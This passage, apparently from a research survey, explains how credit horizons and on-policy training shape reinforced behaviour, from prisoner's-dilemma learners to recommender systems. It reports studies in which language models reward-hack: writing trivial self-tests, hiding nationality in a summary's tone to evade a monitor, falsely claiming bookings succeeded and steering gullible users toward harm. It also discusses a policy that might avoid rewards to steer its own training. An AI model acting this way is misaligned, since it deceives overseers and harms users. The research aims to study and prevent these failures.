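Krueger and colleagues also found cooperation in Q-learning without any outer loop. Q-learning, which textbooks usually class as off-policy, estimates the value of each action and mostly chooses the action with the highest estimate. Because the discount factor was 0, each estimate was just the average reward that had accompanied that action. The learner chose at random on 10% of steps. In three of the five runs shown in the main paper, it kept cooperating on about 80–90% of steps.

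If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, the average reward would be −½ for cooperation and 0 for defection, and the learner would defect. But when the learner has been cooperating, each cooperation nearly always follows another, so the rewards it records for cooperation are near 0. An occasional defection receives ½ and raises the average for defection. Once that average exceeds the one for cooperation, the learner defects repeatedly, receives −½ each time, and the average falls again. In the cooperative runs, both averages hovered around −0.07. The learner credited the present action with a benefit that the previous action had caused, and never credited an action with later reward. Because the same policy had chosen both actions, this error favoured cooperation.

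The result is more fragile than the five runs suggest. Of 30 runs, including those five, ten produced mostly cooperation. All of them also started with the previous move set to cooperation and with one invented record of the learner defecting twice in a row for a reward of −½. Without this kind of start, Q-learning always ended in defection. Once cooperation was established, it lasted through runs of 50,000 steps (the original runs had 3,000), but Krueger and colleagues had no proof that it would last indefinitely.

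Later theory makes cooperation by Q-learners less surprising. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under broad conditions, Q-learners playing against themselves adopt the cooperative rule "win-stay, lose-shift" instead of constant defection. The proof covers the usual two-player game, so it does not replicate the test against a past self.

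The comparison with REINFORCE is the most relevant one for on-policy training. Both algorithms had the same reward and a discount factor of 0, but they could learn opposite behaviour. Which consequences influence a learner therefore depends on how the algorithm assigns the rewards it counts, as well as on the discount factor.

### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. They train N learners on N copies of the environment and move every learner to the next copy after each step. A learner that cooperates then raises the next reward of whichever learner takes its place. Under population-based training this puts cooperators at a disadvantage, because they improve their competitors' scores rather than their own.

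In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of learners without an outer loop. The main exception was small populations with short intervals, where ten learners with an interval of one step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. No Q-learning run with swapping was mostly cooperative.

It failed in a more complicated simulation of a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small neural network learned to predict which article a reader would click, and its prediction determined the top article. Showing an article to a reader type increased that type's interest in similar articles. Reader types that liked their top articles visited more often, so their share of the audience grew. The network trained by ordinary supervised learning, either alone or with population-based training that selected for accuracy among 20 learners every ten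 steps.

The audience shifted in both conditions, typically until a single reader type dominated after a few hundred steps. Krueger and colleagues had built the simulation to shift, so the shift alone isn't evidence of an incentive. Population-based training sped up both the rise in accuracy and the changes in the audience and its interests. Since better predictions might themselves cause more change, Krueger and colleagues also compared learners at equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, there was more change under population-based training than under ordinary training, and at low accuracy there was less. This supports their explanation, but only for capable learners in a simulated environment. The pattern also appeared only when readers' visiting habits changed faster than their interests.

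Context swapping had no significant effect on the shift when combined with population-based training, and mainly made learning worse when used alone. The copies of the site developed different audiences, so a recommender that suited one copy could be wrong for the next. Swapping works best when the copies stay similar, which is hard to ensure if the learners keep changing them.

### Varying the horizon for a language model

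*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) varied the credit horizon while training a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, rather than a single-parameter policy like the one in the prisoner's dilemma. The aim was to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a policy earns high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work together. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The optimization is myopic because each step gets credit only for its own reward. An overseer adds a reward for steps that seem likely to help later, judging them before seeing any results, so that useful preparation is still rewarded.

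In the greenhouse, an overseer who expects the staff to reduce tomorrow's variance could add x to the reward for a forecast of x. The slope of the loss becomes 2θ − 1, so a learner that counts only the same day's reward settles at 0.5. It would settle there even if the overseer were wrong and the staff never read the forecasts, because the update depends on the overseer's belief about tomorrow and not on tomorrow's actual temperature.

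In the first of Farquhar and colleagues' tasks, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. The code's score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Farquhar and colleagues told the model in its prompt that it was a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve. Both conditions used the same scores, but ordinary reinforcement learning credited the tests with the code's later score, while MONA credited them only with their own rating.

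After about 500 training steps, the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning was writing trivial tests. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, then submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten random seeds per method, ordinary training achieved higher measured reward but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. Both models tried writing easy tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced the strategy.

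In the second task, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues generated the data so that the correct answer always matched the applicant's nationality, but matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA reached roughly this average, and ordinary training exceeded it, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in either model's summaries.

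Ordinary training had taught the model to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant, labeled for rejection in the data, than for a Welsh one. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in an application, the ordinarily trained model's reward fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed about the same. The ordinarily trained model still used tone in a run where they accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, so the monitor was not the reason for the concealment. They suspect the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training.

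These experiments test the credit horizon directly, because the two conditions differed in which rewards counted for the first step. A follow-up post, *MONA three month later*, points out that training chatbots on human ratings of single responses is already myopic in this sense. When developers instead credit every step of a long task with the reward for its outcome, they extend the horizon, and training can then find strategies that prepare a later reward.

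### From one step to fifty

Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon between these extremes in a small grid world. The policy is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole, and it earns 1 for each box that goes in, minus 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the policy can block the camera with one box and then push in both. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, training produced the intended behaviour. Longer horizons made blocking the camera more common. When the approval was noisy, the policy needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, and at some intermediate horizons it succeeded without blocking the camera.

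One MONA experiment started with a policy that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA removed this behaviour in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch. This is good evidence that the horizon affects what the updates reinforce, because a method that worked only by keeping the policy from discovering the trick would have failed here.

Heath (2026) partially replicates the original work in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. He reran the grid-world version that uses a table of values instead of a neural network. For PPO, he used data released with the original work, in which ordinary training ended with 91.5% reward hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour, while MONA ended with 0.0% and 99.9%, respectively. The PPO figures confirm what the original runs contained, but they do not come from independent runs.

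Heath's new experiments replaced the ideal approval with approval from trained classifiers. The best run showed no hacking, but only 11.9% intended behaviour. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. A policy that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to cheat, so the result is weak evidence about whether learned approval would remain safe with full training.

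A long horizon doesn't guarantee that training finds every strategy it could credit. Farquhar and colleagues also had two models bid against each other in a series of auctions, where both could have profited by taking turns winning at very low prices. Ordinary training credited them with the profits of the whole series. The models sometimes tried to coordinate, and their rewards rose when they did, but they always returned to bidding up to their limits. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive was present but not pursued. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to problems with the training set-up, so the experiment doesn't show whether the incentive was revealed.

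A short horizon does not rule out harmful strategies either. The first step of such a strategy might earn immediate reward for unrelated reasons, and the learner could then find the rest one step at a time. Total reward also does not always increase with the horizon. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns a total reward of 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

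### Reward by the wrong route

Timing alone does not determine what a learner credits. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried a form of approval that seemed to preserve the short horizon. They had a frozen model make the decision from each summary and scored the summary by the resulting reward. Hacking returned because the reward for the first step now included the summary's effect on the later decision, so the learner could raise that reward by choosing a tone that influenced the frozen model. The researchers therefore advise basing approval on whether a plan looks good to the overseer, not on what happens when someone carries it out.

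Designers can also remove credit for an effect that arrives well within the horizon. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) consider parts of the world that a system should not use to gain reward, such as people's political beliefs. They propose scoring each action as if that part of the world had developed as it would have under some default action. The learner still gets credit for what the action achieves by other routes. Experiments alone can determine this score only for effects one step ahead, so for later effects the designer needs a causal model of the environment.

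In the original greenhouse, where the staff respond on the same day, this method would score every forecast as if the staff had read a default forecast of, say, 0.5. The variance in the score would then be 0.5 for every draw, lower forecasts would score better, and θ would go to 0. The learner also ended up at 0 when the staff's response came a day late, but here the response comes in time to affect the reward.

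The training loop therefore responds to reward only along the paths that its learner credits. It can miss reward that it could easily have had, as the greenhouse and the prisoner's dilemma show. An effect can also persist after credit for it is removed. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt warn that a policy trained by their method may still change people's beliefs systematically, as a side effect of pursuing something else.

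## How each update changes the updates that follow

An update also affects later learning. The more often the rubbish robot picks up the wrapper, the more data later updates have on what to do beside the bin. A different first update would have led to a different second batch and a different second gradient.

The policy gradient does not account for an update's effect on later updates. Expected return J(θ) is the average return of a policy whose parameters stay at θ, and the gradient measures how that average would change if the parameters moved slightly and then stayed fixed. Suppose the robot's developers will either end training tonight or continue for another year. Given the same batch, the learner makes the same update in both cases, although only in the second will it influence further learning. The training loop therefore affects its later updates but does not steer them.

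### A step up that makes the best action rarer

An update can raise expected reward and still make later learning harder. Suppose a policy chooses once per episode among three actions, A, B and C, which always earn rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0. It has one parameter per action, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so only the differences between logits matter. The policy currently chooses A with probability 0.01, B with 0.98 and C with 0.01, so its expected reward is 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.892.

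For a softmax policy, the slope of expected reward with respect to an action's logit is the action's probability times the difference between its reward and the expected reward. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, use this formula to study how such policies learn. With a step size of 0.4, which is also the one in their proofs, the first exact update has these effects:

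| Action | Reward | Probability | Slope for its logit | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0011 | −0.000026 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.0078 | +0.000092 |
| C | 0 | 0.01 | −0.0089 | −0.000066 |

Expected reward rises slightly, to about 0.89206, but A, the best action, becomes less likely. A's reward exceeds the average by much more than B's does, but the policy chooses B 98 times as often, so the slope for B's logit is about seven times as large. Both logits rise, B's by more, and A's probability falls. Expected reward still improves because C's probability falls even more.

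The next gradient is then slightly less favourable to A, because the slope for A is multiplied by A's probability. A result by Mei and colleagues for three actions implies that A will have stopped losing probability by the time it is 4.5 times as likely as C. With exact gradients this takes about 1,200 updates, during which A's probability falls to just under 0.006. A learner using batches of 100 episodes would also sample A less often. About 37% of batches contain no example of A at the start, and about 56% contain none when A's probability is lowest.

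A step of the same length that raised only A's logit would have made A more likely at once and strengthened the later gradients towards it. But its immediate gain in expected reward would have been about an eleventh as large. The gradient is by definition the direction with the largest immediate gain, so the learner doesn't give up immediate gain to strengthen later gradients.

The policy does eventually reach A. Mei and colleagues prove that exact softmax gradients lead to the best policy, and that the shortfall in expected reward after t updates is at most a constant divided by t. The constant can be very large, because it grows with the inverse square of the lowest probability the best action has during training. In one of their examples, three actions have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy is close to the best one after 100 updates.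 When the first two probabilities are swapped, the policy first moves towards the second-best action and needs more than 7,000 updates to get away from it. For problems with many situations, *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes cases where the same method takes exponential time or longer to make substantial progress.

### Learning one skill at a time

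Training on data the policy generates can also slow learning when several skills share a network. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) analyses a small problem of this kind. Suppose a policy sees a red or a blue light and has two buttons. The left button earns 1 under the red light, the right button earns 1 under the blue light, and any other choice earns 0. The policy has a separate parameter for each light and a shared one that favours left or right under both lights. Learning about the red light pushes the shared parameter towards left, while learning about the blue light pushes it towards right.

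Let J₁ and J₂ be the probabilities of pressing the correct button under the red and blue lights. If the learner follows the gradient in very small steps, J₁ changes at the rate

2[J₁(1 − J₁)]² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂)

and J₂ changes at the same rate with the two swapped. When J₁ is 0.1 and J₂ is 0.5, the rates are about −0.006 for red and +0.10 for blue. The policy gets worse at red while it learns blue, even though it has enough parameters to get both right. Once it has mastered blue, the second term vanishes and red can improve. But J₁ is very small by then, so its improvement is very slow at first. The total score stays on a plateau during this time.

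Both skills improve if a teacher instead supplies the correct button every time and the policy learns by supervised training. From the same starting point, the rates become about +0.12 for red and +0.03 for blue. The supervised learning signal for each light is proportional to 1 − J, so it is strongest where the policy is worst. The on-policy signal is proportional to J(1 − J). The extra factor of J appears because the policy must press the correct button before there is any reward to learn from, and it rarely does so for a light it handles badly.

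Schaul and colleagues call the combination of competing skills and self-generated data ray interference, after the shape of one of their diagrams. Removing either one eliminated the plateaus, whether by giving each light its own parameters or by having the learner collect data by pressing buttons at random. In simulations that began with poor performance, the rate of improvement fell to 0.00001 or less at some point in about 20% of on-policy runs. With eight skills instead of two, learning curves looked like staircases, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before.

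This analysis is exact only for the small problem. Schaul and colleagues suggest that plateaus in some Atari games might have the same cause, but they point out that many large systems show no plateaus. They think common engineering practices may prevent them.

### Committing to a worse action

In the examples so far, the learner followed the true gradient and was only slow. A learner that estimates the gradient from samples can get stuck permanently. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) shows this for the natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each step according to how strongly the parameters affect the policy's probabilities. With a softmax policy, this rescaling makes an action's update larger when the action is rare.

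Chung and colleagues' simplest case has two actions, which earn 1 and 0. The learner subtracts a baseline of −1 from each reward, so the better action scores 2 and the worse one scores 1. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the average update, which still favours the better action. But both scores are now positive, so the learner makes whichever action it has just sampled more likely. After a few unlucky draws, the worse action is more probable, so the learner samples it more often and makes it more probable still. Out of 100 runs of 200 steps, 5%, 14% and 22% settled on the worse action at three increasing step sizes. Chung and colleagues also prove that the learner has a positive probability of choosing the worse action forever.

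Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 solves the problem here, because the worse action then has a negative score and becomes less likely when the learner tries it. In an example with three actions, the baseline that makes the updates least noisy can trap the learner, while a higher and noisier baseline reliably leads to the best action. Collecting data with a separate policy that tries every action often enough also breaks the cycle, because a bad update then no longer affects which data the learner gets next.

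*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) describes a more general trade-off between speed and the risk of getting stuck. It defines an action's committal rate as how quickly the action's probability would approach 1 if the learner sampled it every time. The trade-off applies to on-policy learners with no outside information about which action is best. If such a learner is certain to reach the best action, its shortfall shrinks no faster than in proportion to 1/t. If it learns faster than that, it has some chance of never reaching the best action. With exact gradients, by contrast, the natural policy gradient is both certain to reach the best action and exponentially faster than the plain policy gradient.

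*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that the natural gradient converges to the best policy if the learner subtracts a baseline, the policy's current expected reward, from each reward. The baseline works by making the updates less aggressive, and the variance of the estimates can remain unbounded.

The plain softmax gradient avoids the trap, at least in bandits, which are problems with a single situation and one choice per episode. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proves that it converges to the best action with probability 1 if the step size is small enough. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the proof to every constant step size. Both proofs assume that no two actions have exactly the same average reward.

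The update for a sampled action a includes a factor of 1 − π(a), where π(a) is the action's probability. As one action's probability nears 1, this factor approaches zero and the policy commits to that action more and more slowly. Even if the learner sampled the same action every time, the combined probability of the others would fall no faster than in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, and so does the total of these probabilities over time. The learner therefore keeps sampling other actions and can correct its mistakes.

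This can take a very long time. An action with probability 1/t at step t would come up only about 14 times in the first million steps. The proofs also assume a separate parameter for each action, whereas a large network shares its parameters across situations. Language models trained by reinforcement learning often narrow in a similar way. The entropy of their output, a measure of how varied their choices are, can fall sharply early in training. Sampling then produces fewer alternatives for later updates to reinforce.

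### Learners that credit a later update

A learner can take its next update into account if that update is part of the objective. The simplest way is to replace J(θ) with the expected return after one more gradient step of size η:

J(θ + η∇J(θ))

Write θ′ for the parameters after that step. By the chain rule, the gradient of the new objective is

∇J(θ′) + ηH∇J(θ′)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of J at θ. It measures how the gradient changes when the parameters move. The second term credits a change in θ with its effect on the next update, which the standard gradient leaves out.

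Looking one step ahead barely helps in the three-action example. The slopes for the logits of A, B and C become about 0.0011, 0.0077 and −0.0088, so the learner still makes A less likely. A learner's credit for its own future learning has a horizon, as its credit for reward does. This objective covers only one future update, but the benefit of favouring A arrives hundreds of updates later.

Looking ahead is more useful when one update is supposed to make a large difference. Model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, searches for initial parameters from which a policy can learn a new task in one or a few updates. The policy first collects trajectories τ̄ with its initial parameters θ. An update U uses these trajectories to change θ into new parameters U(θ,τ̄), with which the policy collects trajectories τ. MAML optimizes θ for the return R(τ) after the update.

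Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, point out that θ affects R(τ) in two ways. It is the starting point for the update, and it also determines which trajectories the update learns from. Their algorithm, E-MAML, accounts for both by averaging the following expression over samples:

R(τ)∇log π_{U(θ,τ̄)}(τ) + R(τ)∇log π_θ(τ̄)

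The first term is the one in MAML. The second is new, and it makes the early trajectories more likely if the return after the update was high. It doesn't depend on the reward that the early trajectories earned. Suppose the rubbish robot is in an unfamiliar building and gets one update before its real work begins. Driving around to find the bins might earn nothing at first, but the second term reinforces it if the robot does better after the update.

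Stadie and colleagues tested this in Krazy World, a grid whose tiles have effects that change from task to task. Some tiles give reward, some kill the policy and some make it slide, and the policy has to find out which are which. E-MAML improved much faster than MAML, although MAML eventually reached a similar score. This is good evidence that the extra term speeds up learning in an environment built to need it. It is less clear whether the term does so by encouraging exploration, which they leave as an open question.

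Another algorithm, ProMP (proximal meta-policy search), assigns this credit more precisely. *MAME* (2019) credits it with using the causal structure of the problem, meaning that early trajectories can affect the later return only through the update they produce. Let g(τ̄) be the gradient estimate from an early trajectory, α the size of the update, and v the gradient of expected return at the new parameters. The extra term is then

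α[g(τ̄) · v]∇log π_θ(τ̄)

The product g(τ̄) · v is positive if the early trajectory moved the parameters in a direction that raises the later return, and negative if it moved them in a direction that lowers it. An early trajectory therefore gets no credit for a high later return that it did not contribute to.

A learner can also take account of its effect on someone else's updates. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method called LOLA for two policies that learn at the same time. An ordinary learner treats the other policy as a fixed part of the environment. LOLA instead maximizes its own expected return after the other policy has made one ordinary gradient step of size η. Let V¹ and V² be the two expected returns, and θ¹ and θ² the two sets of parameters. Apart from its own step size, LOLA adds this term to the first learner's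 gradient:

η(∇_{θ²}V¹)ᵀ∇_{θ¹}∇_{θ²}V²

The first factor after η measures how much the other policy's parameters affect the first learner's return. The rest measures how the first learner's parameters change the other policy's next update.

Suppose two learners share a yard, and each chooses how much effort to put into cleaning it. The first puts in x, which lowers its reward by x²/2, and gains y from the second's effort y. The second's reward is −(y − x)²/2, so it learns to match the first. An ordinary learner in the first position accounts only for the direct effect of x on its own reward, so it reduces x to 0, and y follows. LOLA's extra term is 1 × 1 × η, so x settles at η. With η = 0.1, both end up at 0.1, and the first learner's reward is 0.095 instead of 0. Once the second learner has matched it, the first would do best with x = 1, for a reward of 0.5, but LOLA stops short of that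 because it accounts for only one step of the other's learning.

Foerster and colleagues found that two ordinary gradient learners usually ended up defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, while two LOLA learners arrived at tit-for-tat, in which each player copies the other's previous move. LOLA also earned the highest average return in a tournament against several other learning methods.

*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* draws a useful distinction here, between anticipating another learner's next step and shaping it.

 

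The step size that one learner assumes for the other may differ from the real one, as that 2020 paper also notes. If the second learner in the yard stopped learning and the assumed η stayed the same, the LOLA learner would keep putting in an effort of 0.1 for no benefit. The accuracy of its assumptions therefore limits how well LOLA can steer the other's learning. E-MAML relies less on assumptions, because its extra term uses returns that the policy earned after the update. If the update worked differently, those returns would change and E-MAML would learn to collect different data.

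Later work found further problems with LOLA's assumptions. *COLA* (2022) notes that LOLA assumes the other policy is an ordinary learner, which is false when both policies use LOLA. According to *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018), LOLA can also move away from points where ordinary learners would settle, because it assumes a response from the other learner that may not occur.

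### Acting in order to learn

Control engineers studied a similar problem long before these algorithms existed. In 1960 Alexander Feldbaum developed dual control, a theory of how to control a system whose properties are initially unknown. Each action affects the system now and also reveals something about how it works, so the best controller considers both effects when choosing an action.

Suppose a known action always earns 0.5. An untried action has a 0.4 probability of earning 1 every time, and otherwise earns 0 every time. With one choice left, the known action is better because the untried one earns only 0.4 on average. With ten choices left, the known action would earn 5 in total, while trying the other action first and then keeping the better one would earn an average of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 9 × 0.5 = 6.7. The first try lowers the expected immediate reward by 0.1, but learning its result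 raises the expected reward from the other nine choices by 1.8.

In general, let b stand for what the controller currently believes about the system. It chooses the action a that maximizes

r(b,a) + E[V(b′)]

where r(b,a) is the expected immediate reward, b′ is what the controller will believe after seeing the result, and V is the best total reward it can expect from then on. The second term includes the value of information because b′ depends on what the action reveals. Feldbaum showed that dynamic programming can solve this problem in principle, by working backwards from the last choice. In practice there are usually far too many possible beliefs, so engineers use approximations.

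A policy-gradient learner also gathers information because its policy is random, but the standard update doesn't favor an action for the information its result would provide. Developers often add a bonus for entropy, which keeps the policy's choices varied. Mei and colleagues' 2020 paper proves that with this bonus, learning with exact gradients converges exponentially fast, although to a compromise between reward and randomness. With rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 and a bonus weight of 0.1, the final policy still chooses the second-best action about 27% of the time. The bonus is a poor substitute for the second term in dual control because it rewards variety equally whether or not the learner would learn anything from it.

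### A reward that the policy never reaches

The policy has some influence over how training changes it, because it produces the training data. Turner gives the example of a capable policy that has earned a reward of 1 whenever it reached a raspberry and now enters a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If the policy never goes to the blueberry, the update can't reinforce that choice, and on-policy training doesn't force the policy to try it.

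Treat each episode as one choice between two actions, and let p be the probability that the policy goes for the blueberry. The slope of expected reward with respect to the blueberry's logit is 99p(1 − p), where 99 is the difference in reward. If p is one in a million, the slope is about 0.0001. The policy then has about a 63% chance of reaching the blueberry at least once in a million episodes, and a single success would produce a very large update. If p is one in a hundred million, the chance over the same number of episodes is about 1%.

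If the blueberry depended on only one choice, the bandit proofs would guarantee that a plain softmax learner eventually finds it. That guarantee weakens when a reward requires several unlikely choices in a row. Suppose it requires two, and either one alone leads to a worse result, so training makes the probability of each fall in proportion to 1/t. The chance of making both in the same episode then falls in proportion to 1/t². Because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is finite (about 1.64), the learner might never find the reward, however long it trains. The discussion of Turner's essay includes the example of a StarCraft program that could earn a million points of reward through a glitch, but only after 300 precise actions.

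None of this requires the policy to have foresight. But Turner suggests that a policy that cares about raspberries and can predict the effects of its own training might deliberately avoid the blueberry. Getting the blueberry would make it more likely to seek blueberries in future, so it would collect fewer raspberries. Such a policy would be steering its own training, even though the learner doesn't credit any update for its effects on later ones.

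One critic replied that a system able to predict such an update could also predict the reward of 100, and would therefore go and get it. This objection is strong for the algorithms the critic had in mind, such as EfficientZero, which learn a model of their environment and use predicted rewards to choose actions. It is weaker for the model-free policy gradients that Turner's essay is about, because nothing in those algorithms makes a policy act on its predictions of reward. But Turner's scenario also requires a lot of the policy, which needs a preference for raspberries, an understanding of how training works, and a tendency to act on both. The standard update doesn't reinforce avoidance for the sake of its effect on later training, so these traits would have to develop for other reasons, such as their usefulness within episodes. There is now evidence that language models can shape the results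 of their own training through what they explore.

Avoiding the blueberry would also be harder under population-based training, because the outer loop would copy any single policy that found it.

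## When the environment is made of people

The person who resets the rubbish robot's room can put the wrapper back on the floor, but they will still remember what the robot did. If it ran over their foot today, they will probably watch it more closely tomorrow. A simulator starts every episode from the same range of conditions, whereas the users of a chatbot or a video app return with memories of earlier visits, and perhaps with new habits or more trust.

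When users return, the starting situation of an episode depends on how earlier versions of the policy treated them. The standard update ignores this dependence, as it did in the case of pedestrians who grew bolder around self-driving cars. Training can therefore have a lasting effect on its environment even though no update gets credit for that effect.

Suppose a chatbot can answer plainly or flatter the user. Users give plain answers a thumbs-up 50% of the time. They give flattery a thumbs-up only 40% of the time at first, but 80% of the time after a month of it. A learner that credits each answer only with the reaction to that answer will flatter less often, because new users prefer plain answers, and so users will never come to like flattery.

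A chatbot could still end up flattering its users in several ways. If users developed the taste for flattery within one long conversation, and the learner credited each reply with all the ratings in that conversation, early flattery would get credit for later approval. If users picked up the taste from a rival product, the original short-sighted learner would start to flatter in response to a change it hadn't caused. Or the company might give a plain version and a flattering version to separate groups for a month, then keep the one with the higher approval in the last week. The flattering version would win by 80% to 50% because it had changed its users' taste.

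A loop can also follow changes that it caused. If new users approved of flattery 60% of the time, the short-sighted learner would flatter them from the start, and their taste for flattery would grow. But it would have flattered them just as readily if their taste had stayed at 60%, so it is not steering their taste. The finished chatbot and its contented users look much the same in all these cases, so it is hard to tell from the outcome which case occurred.

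### Simulated users who give feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on the approval of simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. In each round, the current version of the model talked to users simulated by other language models, which also gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) then made approved answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. The training was on-policy in the sense that each round used the latest policy's conversations, although KTO is not a policy-gradient method.

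The model was rewarded for the feedback it received within a conversation of one or two turns. Even with conversations this short, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged simulated users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and agreed with users who held extreme political views. These conversations lasted one turn and the users already had the wish or view when they began, so the model could earn their approval without changing anything about them.

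In another setting, undecided users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to try it. The simulation then gave them a good experience, and they rated the rest of the conversation more highly. This is the clearest case of training steering a simulated person, because the extra reward came from what the model got the user to do. Williams and colleagues concede that the setup is unrealistic.

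Their most informative experiment varied how users responded. In conversations modelled on therapy, they described some users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and only these users approved of harmful encouragement. Even when such users made up 2% of the population, the trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It gave opposite advice to two users whose descriptions differed almost only in these traits. The result also held when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

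The other 98% of users offered little protection because the policy could tell the groups apart. The user's description is part of the situation, so the policy could learn a separate response for each group, and having few gullible users mostly meant it had less data about them. If the policy had been forced to give everyone the same answer, the majority's disapproval would have outweighed the gullible users' approval.

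When one way of getting approval was blocked, the chatbot also learned another. In a setting where a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Williams and colleagues then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead. A loop that steers towards approval should adapt in this way when the consequences of its actions change.

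These experiments provide less evidence about lasting influence. Every conversation started from a newly generated description, so simulated users carried nothing over from one conversation to the next. Longer conversations of up to ten turns made training unstable and did not clearly increase harmful behaviour.

Simulated users may also respond differently from real ones. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) found that language models predict shifts in people's beliefs only moderately well, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, and systematically misjudge the size of the shifts. In a study of spoken conversations, *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that sycophancy (excessive agreement and affirmation) was nearly universal and affected how people experienced the conversation, but did not change their opinions. Real users might therefore reward a sycophantic chatbot even if it hasn't changed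 their minds.

### Ten recommendations in a row

A recommender system can similarly get more clicks by changing what people like, as well as by finding what they already like. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated users whose preferences drifted towards content they expected to see more of. The researchers also designed the simulation so that users with certain preferences were more predictable, and therefore easier to engage.

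Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders with PPO over sequences of ten recommendations. A short-sighted recommender got credit only for immediate engagement, and another for engagement over the whole sequence. To see how this affected users, the researchers also re-scored the chosen items by the preferences each user had at the start and, as a rough control, by the preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that chose at random.

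| Total score, by the user's | Short-sighted | Whole sequence | Whole sequence, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Crediting the recommender for engagement over the whole sequence raised engagement by about 31%, but judged by the users' initial preferences, what they chose was worth almost nothing to them. The short-sighted recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but less. That shift was a side effect, because its training did not credit later engagement. The additional shift appeared when training did credit later engagement, which is good evidence of steering.

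The last column shows a recommender whose reward also included the two re-scored measures. It kept users much closer to where they would otherwise have been, but got somewhat less engagement.

Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a simulation in which a recommender would benefit from changing users' preferences, so the result does not show how often this is true in practice. They also trained recommenders on a model of the users learned from past interactions. The penalty still worked. For the unpenalized recommender, however, the learned model predicted a combined score of 7.17 on the three measures, while the true score was 3.36. A company that relied on such a model before launch could underestimate the unwanted influence.

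### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

A field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms shows a recommender system adapting to its users. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to bed. For about a week in 2022, the platform raised the ranking of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users, until each had received one. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

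During the campaign, night-time use was 14.75% higher in the treated group and total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks after the campaign, night-time use was still 3.6% higher. The effect may have lasted because the campaign had changed the users, or because the recommender had learned from their reactions.

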